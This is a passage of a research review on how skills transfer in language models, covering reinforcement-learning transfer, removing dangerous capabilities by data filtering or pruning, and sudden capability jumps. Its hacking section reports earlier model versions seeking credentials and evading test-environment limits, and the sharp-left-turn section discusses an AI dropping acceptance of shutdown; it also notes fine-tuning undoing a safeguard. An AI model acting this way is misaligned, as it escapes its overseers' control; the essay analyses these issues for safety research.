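Researchers disagree about why random rewards work. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes this to contamination, meaning the test problems were in the training text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model could reconstruct only 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B, a larger relative of the model that Yang and colleagues trained.

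*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes instead that random rewards work mainly by making the model more confident in answers it already favours. The training method limits how far each update can change the model, and this produces the effect even when the rewards are meaningless. Gains in models outside the Qwen family also suggest that contamination is not the only cause.

The prompt also affects the outcome. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training with random rewards in which strings of random tokens replaced the questions. The results depended sharply on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. If the instruction leads the model to produce useful reasoning, some of the random rewards will reinforce that reasoning.

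Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to solve problems that its base model could not. Cheng and colleagues trained models on all six domains and compared them with their base models over many attempts per problem. On competition mathematics, the smaller base model caught up with its trained version after 64 attempts. On a logic puzzle that was probably rare in pretraining, both trained models solved problems that their base models did not. Training seems to draw out mathematical ability that the smaller model already had, but to build some new skill in logic.

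To separate the two in the transfer matrix, researchers would need a fifth copy of the model, trained with random rewards. Subtracting its gains from those of the other copies would show how much the training content added.

### Gains from readable answers

Some apparent transfer is only a change in how a model writes its answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example in which a base model and its reinforcement-trained version both chose option B for a question about speed. The base model stated its choice in a sentence, while the trained version put the letter in the box that mathematics training often requires. A grading program that looked only in the box marked the base model wrong.

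Lyu scored the same answers twice, once with existing grading programs and once with a program that could read both answer formats. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics fell from 22.5 points to 4.0. Format accounted for 82% of the original gain, or 77% when other language models read the answers.

These figures come from Lyu's own prompts and don't apply directly to published results. For a grading program that also looked for letters in the text, the share was 56%. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, it was about 2%. The problem may therefore be much smaller in large models, though that pair also used a different training recipe.

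The science column of the transfer matrix looks particularly weak as evidence of transfer, because the untrained model scored well below the 25% expected from guessing. After training on mathematics, logic or puzzles, it scored 19.6%, 21.5% and 29.2% respectively, about what it would score if it had learned only to end every answer with a letter. Only science training raised the score clearly above the guessing rate, to 36.9%.

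Apart from mathematics, the gains were roughly proportional, which suggests a common cause. That cause could simply be a general habit of giving readable answers.

*Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that code training raised a base model's average on two logic tests by 13.5 points. The whole gain came from one test, where the score rose from 0.3% to 31.2%. On the other, it fell from 17.9% to 13.9%. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions scored 31.5% on the first test without any code training, so the base model had most likely learned to present its answers properly, not to solve logic puzzles.

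Training on code lowered the base model's score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, from 56.4% to 50.8%, but raised the instruction-following version's score from 69.0% to 72.0%. The format of the prompt can affect the score more than code training did. After training on riddles, the instruction-following model scored 73.2% on MATH-500 when the prompt had the same format as in training, but 1.8% with another common format.

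### Models that already follow instructions

Transfer should be smaller in models that already give readable answers, because some of the easy gains have already been made. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, compared 18 reinforcement-trained models with their starting models, all of which could already follow basic instructions. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the domains the training covered and fell by 3.2 points in others. Outside their training domains, 12 of the 18 models got worse, three of them by more than 23 points, while one improved by 24.

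Those models had been trained in many different ways, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a small model, each on 40,000 problems from one domain: mathematics, code, or subjects that need broad knowledge, such as law and medicine. Overall, no copy improved significantly outside its own domain. Mathematics training helped with code, and knowledge training helped with mathematics, but mathematics and code training both lowered scores on knowledge questions.

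Hu and colleagues conclude that poor transfer is inherent in this kind of training, but their results leave room for doubt. Mathematics training lowered the small model's scores in the other domains by 1.8 points, while the same training raised a Llama model's scores by 1.4, a statistically significant gain. They treat the two results as equivalent because mathematics improved by about 5 points more than the other domains in both models. That gap is a fair measure of how specialised the gains are, but it doesn't show that transfer was negative in one model and positive in the other.

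### Reinforcement learning and imitation

The training method can matter more than the subject. The copy that Huan and colleagues fine-tuned on worked solutions got much worse at tasks that need little reasoning. But on reasoning tasks outside mathematics, both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning seemed to transfer well. The average score on those tasks rose from 30.2% to 51.0% with reinforcement learning and to 45.3% with fine-tuning.

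Much of that gain comes from a single planning test, where either method raised the score from 10.7% to over 65%. On the other three tests, which cover science, coding and medicine, reinforcement learning raised the average from 36.6% to 46.2%, but fine-tuning raised it only to 37.5%.

Some of the damage from fine-tuning is also in how the model answers. Its score on a yes-or-no test of whether a text contains invented facts fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form. Developers would still have to fix this, but it doesn't show that the model had lost the underlying knowledge.

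Huan and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the difference. Reinforcement learning strengthens some of the model's own answers, whereas fine-tuning trains it to imitate text that another model wrote. The fine-tuned copies' word choices moved further from the base model's, which fits this explanation. Changes in internal activity explain less. On tasks that need little reasoning, the measure of these changes was 36.9 for reinforcement learning and 38.2 for fine-tuning, although only the fine-tuned copy got worse at those tasks.

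A third method combines features of both. In Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, a student model wrote its own answers while a teacher model rated each token. When both models came from the same base model, mathematics practice improved the student's coding about as much as coding practice did. When they came from different base models, coding practice improved it much more. A teacher that was weak in science lowered the student's science score even when all the practice problems were mathematical. This transfer is weak evidence about what mathematics and code have in common, because the student seems to copy the teacher's general way of reasoning.

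The same mathematics problems can help or harm another skill depending on the training method and the starting model, so every transfer matrix is specific to both. This fits poorly with the three accounts, which treat transfer as a property of the skills.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Agents are models that act over many steps, for example by clicking through a website. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model in five simulated environments and tested each copy in all five. The table gives the gains in points.

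| Trained on | Shopping | Search | Crafting | Household | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping website | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| Questions with a search engine | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| Crafting game | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| Household tasks | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| Grid world | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The larger model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.4 points in the others. The model with 3 billion parameters gained 50.7 and 3.3 points. Transfer within one environment was much stronger, just as near transfer is stronger than far transfer in people. For example, training only on easy shopping tasks raised the larger model's score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%.

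The details suggest that gains transfer through specific skills the tasks share. The agent learned to write better queries and pick out relevant information by practicing with a search engine, and these skills also helped it shop. Shopping practice improved the grid-world score by 12.2 points, but grid-world practice lowered the shopping score by 18.3. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on that list, which hurt its shopping.

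Earlier training did not make later training more effective here either. Xi and colleagues tried all 20 ordered pairs of environments. Scores were lower than after training in one environment in 15 of the 20 cases, with an average change of −2.3 points, although the paper describes the later results as matching or exceeding those of training in one environment. Each baseline is a single run used in four comparisons, so one lucky run could make four results look bad. Even so, the results show no sign of the general benefit that mutualism predicts.

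Companies that sell training environments have an interest in showing that the skills transfer. One of them is the data company Surge AI, which built Corecraft, a simulated customer support department. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, 2026) reports that after GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, was trained on 1,000 tasks, its success rate on 150 others rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. The model also gained 4.5 points on an outside test of calling software tools and 7.4 on a simulated retail service desk.

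These gains are plausible, but a retail service desk is close to customer support, so this is mostly near transfer. Mehta credits the environment's realism, among other features, but testing that would require a comparison with a less realistic environment. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) made such comparisons and found that realism was not a main factor. Training on Sokoban, a simple game of pushing boxes around a grid, improved performance in a simulated science laboratory more than training on realistic household tasks did. Transfer was stronger from environments that gave the agent more information to process and required more planning.

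### Which account fits best

The sampling account fits best, particularly process overlap theory, in which success requires both general and domain-specific processes. Suppose the general part of an answer includes presenting it readably, and post-training raises the chance of getting that part right from 0.5 to 0.8. Every score would then be multiplied by 1.6, so mathematics would rise from 40% to 64%, logic from 21% to 34% and puzzles from 2% to 3%.

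The actual scores after training in other domains were 58% to 63% for mathematics, 26% to 33% for logic and 4% to 6% for puzzles. These scores explain why mathematics gained so much, without assuming that logic has eight times as many parts. The model already had most of what was specific to mathematics, so improving the general part helped it more there.

A latent-factor account in which the common cause multiplies scores would predict the same figures. The unevenness of transfer favours many parts over one cause. For example, search practice helped shopping a lot, while grid-world practice did harm. The evidence from Yang and colleagues alone is too noisy to decide between the two accounts.

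Mutualism fits the transfer matrix only because it is flexible. It allows 12 couplings between the four skills, one for each of the matrix's 12 gains in unpractised skills, and each coupling can take any value, including a negative one. Mutualism's distinctive prediction is that skill in one domain speeds up later learning in another. This prediction did poorly when Yang, Xi and their colleagues tested 32 pairs, because earlier training lowered the final score in 22 of them.

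The sampling account can also fit many different results if researchers choose the shared parts after seeing them. They could test it properly by measuring how similarly a model processes two tasks internally, predicting the transfer between the tasks from that similarity, and only then training the model.

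## Removing one skill while keeping the rest

A developer might want a model that is excellent at biology and programming but can't help anyone make a weapon or break into a computer. Whether this is possible depends on how skills are connected. The three theories were not written to address this problem, so the predictions below are extrapolations.

In the latent-factor account, a developer can remove one skill without weakening the others, but the removal doesn't last. Suppose a dangerous skill has a loading of 0.7 on the common cause, and a developer removes enough of the part specific to that skill to lower its score by one standard deviation. The score returns to its old level once the common cause has risen by 1/0.7, or about 1.4, standard deviations.

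In the sampling account, the cost depends on the overlap. The invented arithmetic test used 49 parts out of 100, and destroying all of them would also destroy about half the parts behind every other test. The developer could instead destroy only the parts that no other test uses. If the overlap is random, there are about eight of these:

49 × 0.36 × 0.64 × 0.75 = 8.5

The last three numbers are the chances that vocabulary, shape puzzles and memory span don't use a given part. If the overlap is uneven, removing a skill that relies mostly on parts other skills don't use would do little harm to the rest, much as brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the others.

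Mutualism predicts that the other skills will partly restore the missing one and weaken slightly themselves. In the example of 16 abilities with couplings of 0.05, suppose withholding practice cuts one ability's own limit almost to zero. That ability would then settle at 8.6 instead of 12, and each of the others at 11.4.

### Parts that tasks share

A circuit is a small group of components inside a language model that together do one job. In 2023, Jack Merullo and colleagues compared the circuits for two tasks in a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In one task, the model had to work out who receives the drink in a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In the other, it read a list of coloured objects and named the colour of one of them.

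The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads, the components that move information between words. The model was much worse at the colour task, but its accuracy on that task rose from 49.6% to 93.7% when the researchers adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit work more like the other one.

The sampling account requires overlap like this, between tasks that don't look alike. But the evidence comes from two simple tasks in a small, old model, and finding a shared part doesn't show how much damage removing it would do.

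In *To Mix or To Merge*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples. They then trained five copies with reinforcement learning, one each on mathematics, coding, science, following instructions and using software tools. In the layer they examined, each kind of training changed roughly 30% of the weights.

The overlap between two copies is the number of weights that changed in both divided by the number that changed in at least one. It was between 0.45 and 0.48 for every pair, compared with 0.18 for random changes. If each copy changed the same number of weights, coding training also changed about 64% of the weights that mathematics training changed, compared with 30% by chance.

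However, the overlap hardly varies between pairs, while transfer varies a lot. Mathematics training raised the score on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, from 42.7% to 58.5%, but the tool-use score only from 50.1% to 50.3%. Yet mathematics overlaps with tool use at least as much as with science. Reinforcement learning may tend to change the same weights whatever the task.

The direction of the weight changes is more informative. Wang and colleagues found that the shared weights changed in somewhat similar directions for every pair of domains, and the similarity was greater among mathematics, coding and science, which improved each other. This fits the crowding explanation of interference. But a symmetric measure can't show whether transfer is stronger one way than the other. Tool-use training raised one coding score by 7.0 points, while coding training raised the tool-use score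 by 0.6.

Most of the weights that changed when the model learned a skill also changed in the copies that learned something else, so a list of them is a poor guide to which weights to cut to remove that skill.

### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied the reverse problem of keeping one skill while discarding the rest. They first asked whether a network can learn a narrow skill in isolation, using odd-or-even tasks like those in Ziming Liu and colleagues' experiments. Four small tasks used four digits each, and a composite task used all 16.

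None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite task learned it from two billion examples. When the training also included the four small tasks, 27 of 40 learned it, typically within 200 million examples, even though only a fifth of those examples came from the composite task. This is probably because a network can solve the small tasks in one layer and combine the four answers in the next, without ever processing 16 digits at once.

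A developer could block a skill like this by withholding its component skills, but customers often want those components. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived. They point out that self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

They then trained networks on two unrelated groups of these tasks and tried to remove one group while keeping the other by deleting neurons, starting with those that mattered least to the group they wanted to keep. Even after they had deleted as many as they could without harming that group, a little retraining often brought back some of the unwanted skill. Many networks used some of the same neurons for both groups, even though the groups had no digits in common and there was no reason for the neurons to be shared.

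How entangled the skills were depended heavily on the random starting point of training. In some networks, the same procedure removed the unwanted skill completely. This fits poorly with the original sampling account, because it means that overlap depends partly on chance in training, not only on what two tasks require.

Entangled skills can sometimes be separated. In the example that Michaud and colleagues report in detail, they trained a network further on the skill they wanted to keep, with a penalty that pushed all the weights of less useful neurons towards zero. After that, they could not recover the unwanted skill, no matter how few neurons they deleted.

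Results in a real language model were less clear-cut. Michaud and colleagues deleted parts of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and retrained what was left on Python code. The resulting models predicted code better than models of the same size trained from scratch on the same amount of data. But after enough retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python, so there was apparently no separate set of Python neurons to keep. The experiment doesn't show whether the smaller models had lost their other skills, because the researchers tested them only on Python.

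They end by asking how much of a general model a narrow one needs to do its task equally well, a question on which the sampling and latent-factor accounts differ. If a general model is a large collection of circuits for particular tasks, it should be possible to move just the relevant ones into a narrow model without making it worse at its task. If the general model's intelligence comes from a single algorithm, a narrow model might need nearly all of that algorithm.

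### Filtering biology out of pretraining

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning a skill by choosing its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list taken from specialist biology papers. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. The filtered models were trained on slightly more of the remaining text to reach the same total.

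O'Brien and colleagues tested the target skill with four-option questions about facts that relate to biological threats but are harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately. On that version, filtered models did about as well as guessing.

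They found no loss in abilities outside biology, including common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge. That is good news for developers, but it only mildly tests the sampling account, which predicts little damage to skills that share few parts with the target and most of the damage in ordinary biology. Mutualism predicts slower growth everywhere, but one specialised area of biology is much less than one ability in 16, so the effect could easily be too small to see.

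The knowledge was also fairly hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant text, and the models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid it, which suggests that suppressing knowledge after pretraining leaves much of it in place.

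However, when O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and apply them. Circuit breaking did stop the models from using the passage, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either method alone, but no combination held up when the models were both fine-tuned and given such a passage.

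### Hacking and general coding skill

Hacking may be harder to separate from the skills developers want. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so much better at hacking than its predecessors. If Anthropic had trained it specifically to hack, leaving out that training might have prevented the problem.

According to Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the company did not explicitly train the model for its cybersecurity abilities, which followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) likewise attributes them to the model's strength in reasoning and in writing software as an agent. In another description of the model, Anthropic argues that a model able to understand and modify complex software can also find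 flaws in it.

The argument is plausible. In one test described in Anthropic's system card, the model received a collection of crashes in Firefox's code and had to work out which ones an attacker could exploit, then write a program that used one to copy a secret file. Except for the last step, much of this is what a good programmer does when tracking down a bug.

But "not explicitly trained" doesn't rule out indirect training. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further and reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all. Still, pretraining text normally includes a good deal about computer security, and the model may also have practised hacking without anyone intending it. According to the system card, earlier versions sometimes searched for passwords and other credentials, or tried to get around the limits of their test environments, to finish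 a task. If such shortcuts ever earned a reward during training, reinforcement learning would have strengthened them.

Measuring how much of the skill was general requires a comparison, but Anthropic's account describes a single model. The Chinese company Moonshot came closer to one in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and planned to publish its weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data.

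| Model | Score on a hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without it | 81% |

The score rose by 57.5 points from one model to the next with the material, and by 48 points, or 83% as much, without it. The difference in points slightly understates the effect of removing the material, because scores were near the maximum and the model without it failed twice as often as the model with it. Still, although the company removed the material to weaken the new model's hacking, that model was far better at hacking than its predecessor.

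This looks like the latent-factor prediction, in which general progress outweighs the removal of something specific. It also fits the sampling account if hacking shares most of its parts with coding and reasoning. The two accounts differ on how deeper cuts to hacking would affect coding. If Moonshot had pushed the hacking score back down to 33%, the sampling account predicts that coding would have suffered badly, while under the latent-factor account it could have survived intact.

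The removal may also have been shallow. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) infers from the two models' similar size that they share a base and differ mainly in post-training. K3.1 Pro received much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. If the base is the same, K3.1 Pro still had whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining, and better general training could have helped the model use it.

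Anthropic instead restricted who could use the skill. It gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, monitored their use, and planned to block most requests to develop attacks when it released later models to the general public. The model can still find flaws for people who want to fix them. Moonshot could not rely on this approach, because anyone with a model's weights can run it without these controls.

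### Why facts may be easier to remove

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents. However capable a model is, it can't infer which mutation appeared in a particular experiment without a description of it. They don't expect filtering to work as well for tendencies such as toxicity, which require no precise knowledge. In other studies, filtering out toxic and harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

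Extending this idea to skills is an extrapolation, but the same reasoning applies. If a skill consists of general parts, a model can learn the parts from harmless text and then only has to combine them. Zhao and colleagues found that training models to combine some skills also helped them combine skills left out of that training. So removing every example of a dangerous combination from the training data may not remove a model's ability to produce it.

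The chess experiments of Marosi and Antal are a cleaner test than either hacking case. Models learned most of what they needed to reply to a check from the rest of chess, even if they had never seen one. Earlier training helped much less with the scrambled rule, which resembles an isolated fact because nothing else the model has learned implies it.

So the biology, chess and hacking results all support the same conclusion, but comparing the biology and hacking cases is risky. O'Brien and colleagues filtered data throughout pretraining, while Moonshot probably changed only later training. O'Brien's models were also hundreds of times smaller than Kimi and not very capable. A stronger model might work out some of the missing biology or look it up.

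Biology and hacking both require facts and skill. An attacker benefits from knowing about flaws in particular programs, and a filter could remove that information. Someone making a biological weapon would need laboratory skills and the ability to solve unexpected problems, which multiple-choice questions don't measure. The filtered models' low scores therefore don't show that filtering would stop a capable model from helping with the practical work, especially if the model could search for the facts.

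The biology result counts against reading too much into a general factor. Across finished models, scores on knowledge tests correlate with scores on nearly every other test, so the correlations alone would suggest that a model with good general abilities has this biology knowledge too. O'Brien and colleagues separated the two by changing the training data. A skill can load highly on the general factor and still be separable from the rest, because the correlation may only reflect that developers usually train their models on similar text.

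## Sudden and broad capability jumps

A jump in capability is sudden if scores rise faster than the earlier trend, and broad if they rise in many domains at once. A model could improve suddenly at chess alone, or improve in every domain while staying on trend. A jump that was both sudden and broad would be the most dangerous kind, because the model could gain harmful abilities before anyone thought to test for them.

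Whether a jump looks sudden also depends on what you plot the scores against. If a company's next model uses a hundred times as much compute as its last, scores may rise sharply from one release to the next and still lie exactly on the scaling law's curve.

### How a jump could arise under each account

The three theories don't cover jumps in AI, so these predictions are extrapolations. In the latent-factor account, a sudden and broad jump requires a jump in the common cause, which would raise every skill in proportion to its loading. A jump in a single skill would need a different cause.

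Pretraining loss falls smoothly with scale, so the common cause would probably jump only if a developer took an unusually large step in scale or found a much better training method. Scores on a single benchmark can still rise steeply, because they follow an S-shaped curve as capability grows. Three equal steps in capability might take a score from 2% to 12%, then to 50%, then to 88%. But benchmarks differ in difficulty, so their scores would rise steeply at different times.

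In the sampling account, the effect of a new part depends on how parts combine. If their effects add up, gaining one of the 64 parts behind the vocabulary test hardly matters. If a task needs all its parts at once, performance can rise sharply when the last one is in place.

Suppose every task needs one general part and five specific parts drawn at random from 100. A model with 80 of the specific parts but without the general one can't do any task. Once it learns the general part, it can do about a third of all tasks. Learning an 81st specific part would then add only about 2% of all tasks. A sudden and broad jump therefore requires a part that many tasks need and that the model learns late. According to the theory of quanta, such parts are rare, because models learn the most widely useful ones first.

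### Critical coupling

Mutualism can produce a much larger broad jump. With *W* abilities, equal limits *K* and equal couplings *c*, the steady-state formula puts every ability's final level at

K/(1 − c(W − 1))

| Abilities | Coupling | c(W − 1) | Final level, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |

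Strengthening the couplings by a fifth, from 0.05 to 0.06, multiplies every final level by 2.5. With the couplings at 0.05, adding four ordinary abilities to the original 16 multiplies the final levels by five, even though the original 16 keep the same limits and couplings. A 21st ability would bring c(W − 1) to 1, where the formula breaks down.

The growth equation describes what happens at that point. If all abilities are at the same level *x*, it becomes

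dx/dt = ax + (c(W − 1) − 1) × ax²/K

When c(W − 1) is below 1, the second term is negative and growth eventually stops. When it equals 1, the second term is zero and growth is exponential. When it is above 1, the second term is positive and the level reaches infinity in a finite time. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* quotes the ecologist Robert May, who called such growth an "orgy of mutual benefaction".

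Below the critical value, the rise is large but takes time. Suppose the limits are 3 and all 20 abilities start at 12 and grow towards a new level of 60. Reaching 54 would take them nearly half as long as the original 16 abilities took to grow from 0.05 to 10.8. The mutualism account therefore predicts a broad rise that may or may not be fast enough to count as sudden.

The surge also depends on every ability helping every other equally. With unequal couplings, the critical point comes when the largest eigenvalue of the coupling matrix (roughly, its overall strength of feedback) reaches 1. In the earlier example of four groups of four abilities, with couplings of 0.08 within groups and 0.02 between them, the eigenvalue is 3 × 0.08 + 12 × 0.02 = 0.48, so abilities reach 1.9 times their limits. Adding a fifth group of four raises this to only 2.3, because most of the new couplings are weak.

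Real systems have limits that the equation leaves out. A model has a fixed number of parameters and a finite amount of text to learn from, and its performance on any skill cannot exceed a perfect score. Van der Maas and his co-authors also cite a mathematical result showing that tiny random disturbances prevent the unbounded growth.

Competition weakens the surge further. If mutual help adds 0.05 to the coupling between each pair of abilities and competition for room in the model subtracts 0.02, the net coupling is 0.03 and the multiple falls from 4 to 1.8. If competition outweighs help and the net coupling is −0.02, the 16 abilities settle at 77% of their limits. Longpre and colleagues found that most pairs of languages slowed each other down, and in the post-training experiments earlier practice rarely helped later learning. These results give no evidence that language models are near a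 critical coupling.

### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multistep reasoning and some kinds of translation as examples. Models below a certain size performed no better than chance, and those above it did much better.

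In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the choice of score produced many of these jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the grader accepts it only if all ten are right. As the chance of getting each token right rises, the score changes like this:

| Chance of getting each token right | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A plot of the score alone would show a model that fails completely and then suddenly succeeds. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out, Schaeffer and colleagues said only that smoother scores make the change predictable, not that researchers should avoid all-or-nothing scores. For safety, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because a program for breaking into a computer is useless if one crucial line is wrong.

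Some jumps still appear when performance is scored differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tested checkpoints on MMLU and a similar Chinese benchmark, measuring accuracy, the probability a model gave to the right option, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of its probabilities. All three measures began to improve clearly only when pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This fits a latent-factor account in which the common cause improves smoothly but has little effect on a test until it passes a threshold.

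Chance can also make smooth progress look sudden. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained copies of models that differed only in their random starting points. On some tasks, the copies split into those that learned the task and those that didn't, and the share that learned it rose continuously with model size. A researcher who trains only one copy of each size can therefore see a sudden jump from failure to success.

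The clearest evidence for real jumps comes from inside training runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, each trained from ten random starting points. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. The probability it gave to the right token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The jump came at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models, while some small models never made the jump at all.

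The jump happened when several attention heads learned which tokens to attend to. The sequence task required one head to find the previous token and another to copy the right one. Baherwani and colleagues imposed the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump on the checkpoint before it. This restored most of the missing performance. The sampling account predicts this for a task that needs several parts at once.

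These jumps were sudden but mostly narrow. Each involved a single prompt in a small model, and their timing varied at random, so there is no reason to expect many of them to coincide. The ability to learn from examples in the prompt may be an exception. It helps with a wide range of tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues cite earlier work in which it also appeared within a short window of training.

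Capability gains look much smoother in large comparisons of finished models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis by Sun and Wang of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. The analysis found no sharp transition on any of the 12. This doesn't contradict the training experiments, because a benchmark draws on many skills and, as in the theory of quanta, many abrupt gains can add up to a smooth rise.

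### The sharp left turn

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicted a much larger jump. He expects that some AI will eventually generalize so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. He expects that its alignment, meaning its disposition to do what its developers want, will not generalize along with its capabilities. He calls this the sharp left turn.

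His main example is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants by giving them hunger and sexual desire. Once people could reason about reproduction, they invented contraception instead of adopting reproduction as their goal. They also built aircraft that fly faster and higher than any animal, although natural selection had never favored their ancestors for designing aircraft.

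Soares explains the difference by comparing general competence to a well. Many kinds of training pull an AI into it because they teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. But a competent AI can pursue almost any goal, and nothing comparable pulls it towards its developers' goals. If it pursues some other goal, a habit of accepting shutdown that worked in training might fail once the AI understands that shutdown would stop it from reaching that goal.

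The argument doesn't depend on an AI rewriting itself. Soares points out that people overtook other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

Critics dispute both halves of the argument. The review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* sets out their views, though it is mostly pessimistic itself. According to Quintin Pope, people pulled ahead of other animals because they began to pass on ideas much more efficiently, so each generation could build on the last. Language models already learn from human culture, so they can't make that particular leap again.

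The review answers that for knowledge to grow, people must judge which ideas make sense and build on the good ones, as well as pass ideas on. They can do this even without an external check, as mathematicians did long before computers could verify proofs. An AI that learned to do this in every field could go far beyond existing knowledge. According to the review, this transition will probably happen more gradually than in a single training run, perhaps over a couple of years.

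On alignment, Beren Millidge argues that it is usually easier to know what people want than to work out how to achieve it. You can object to someone making a plague without knowing how to make one. If training can teach an AI such preferences, they could guide it in situations far beyond its current abilities. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace question the evolutionary example, because people still want children and the human population is in the billions.

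The disagreement depends largely on whether an AI's good intentions are robust. Soares would not count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence of this robustness, because the model may understand what people want without caring about it. Millidge's argument is persuasive if a model has acquired the right preferences, but it doesn't show that training produces them.

Soares's well most resembles the latent-factor account, since every kind of training would strengthen one general competence. The uneven transfer that Yang, Xi and their colleagues found suggests that models of the size they tested don't work that way. Soares was writing about much more capable systems, and he admits that his view is hard to test in advance. He says he might change his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp turn, but he does not specify the thresholds.

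### Reasoning models

The closest thing to a sudden and broad jump in recent years is the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress since 2023. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best fitted three of the measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves fitted individual measures almost as well, so the break may have been less sharp.

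The acceleration was less broad than it sounds. It appeared in Epoch's general index, an index of mathematics tests and the length of software tasks that models can complete. Epoch considers all three heavily weighted towards mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, WeirdML, also tests programming but showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

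A jump in a common cause should have raised WeirdML scores too. The sampling account can explain the pattern if models learned a widely useful part, such as working through a problem at length, that helped less under WeirdML's restrictions. Developers' effort explains the pattern equally well, since developers had not focused their training on conditions like WeirdML's. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so the data might not show an acceleration even if there was one.

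Long leads on a general index are another possible sign of broad jumps. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-4 led Epoch's general index for about a year from March 2023, while the next-longest lead, held by the reasoning model o1, lasted just over three months. This may mean that GPT-4 was a bigger broad jump than any model since, or only that its rivals were slow to catch up.

### Longer tasks

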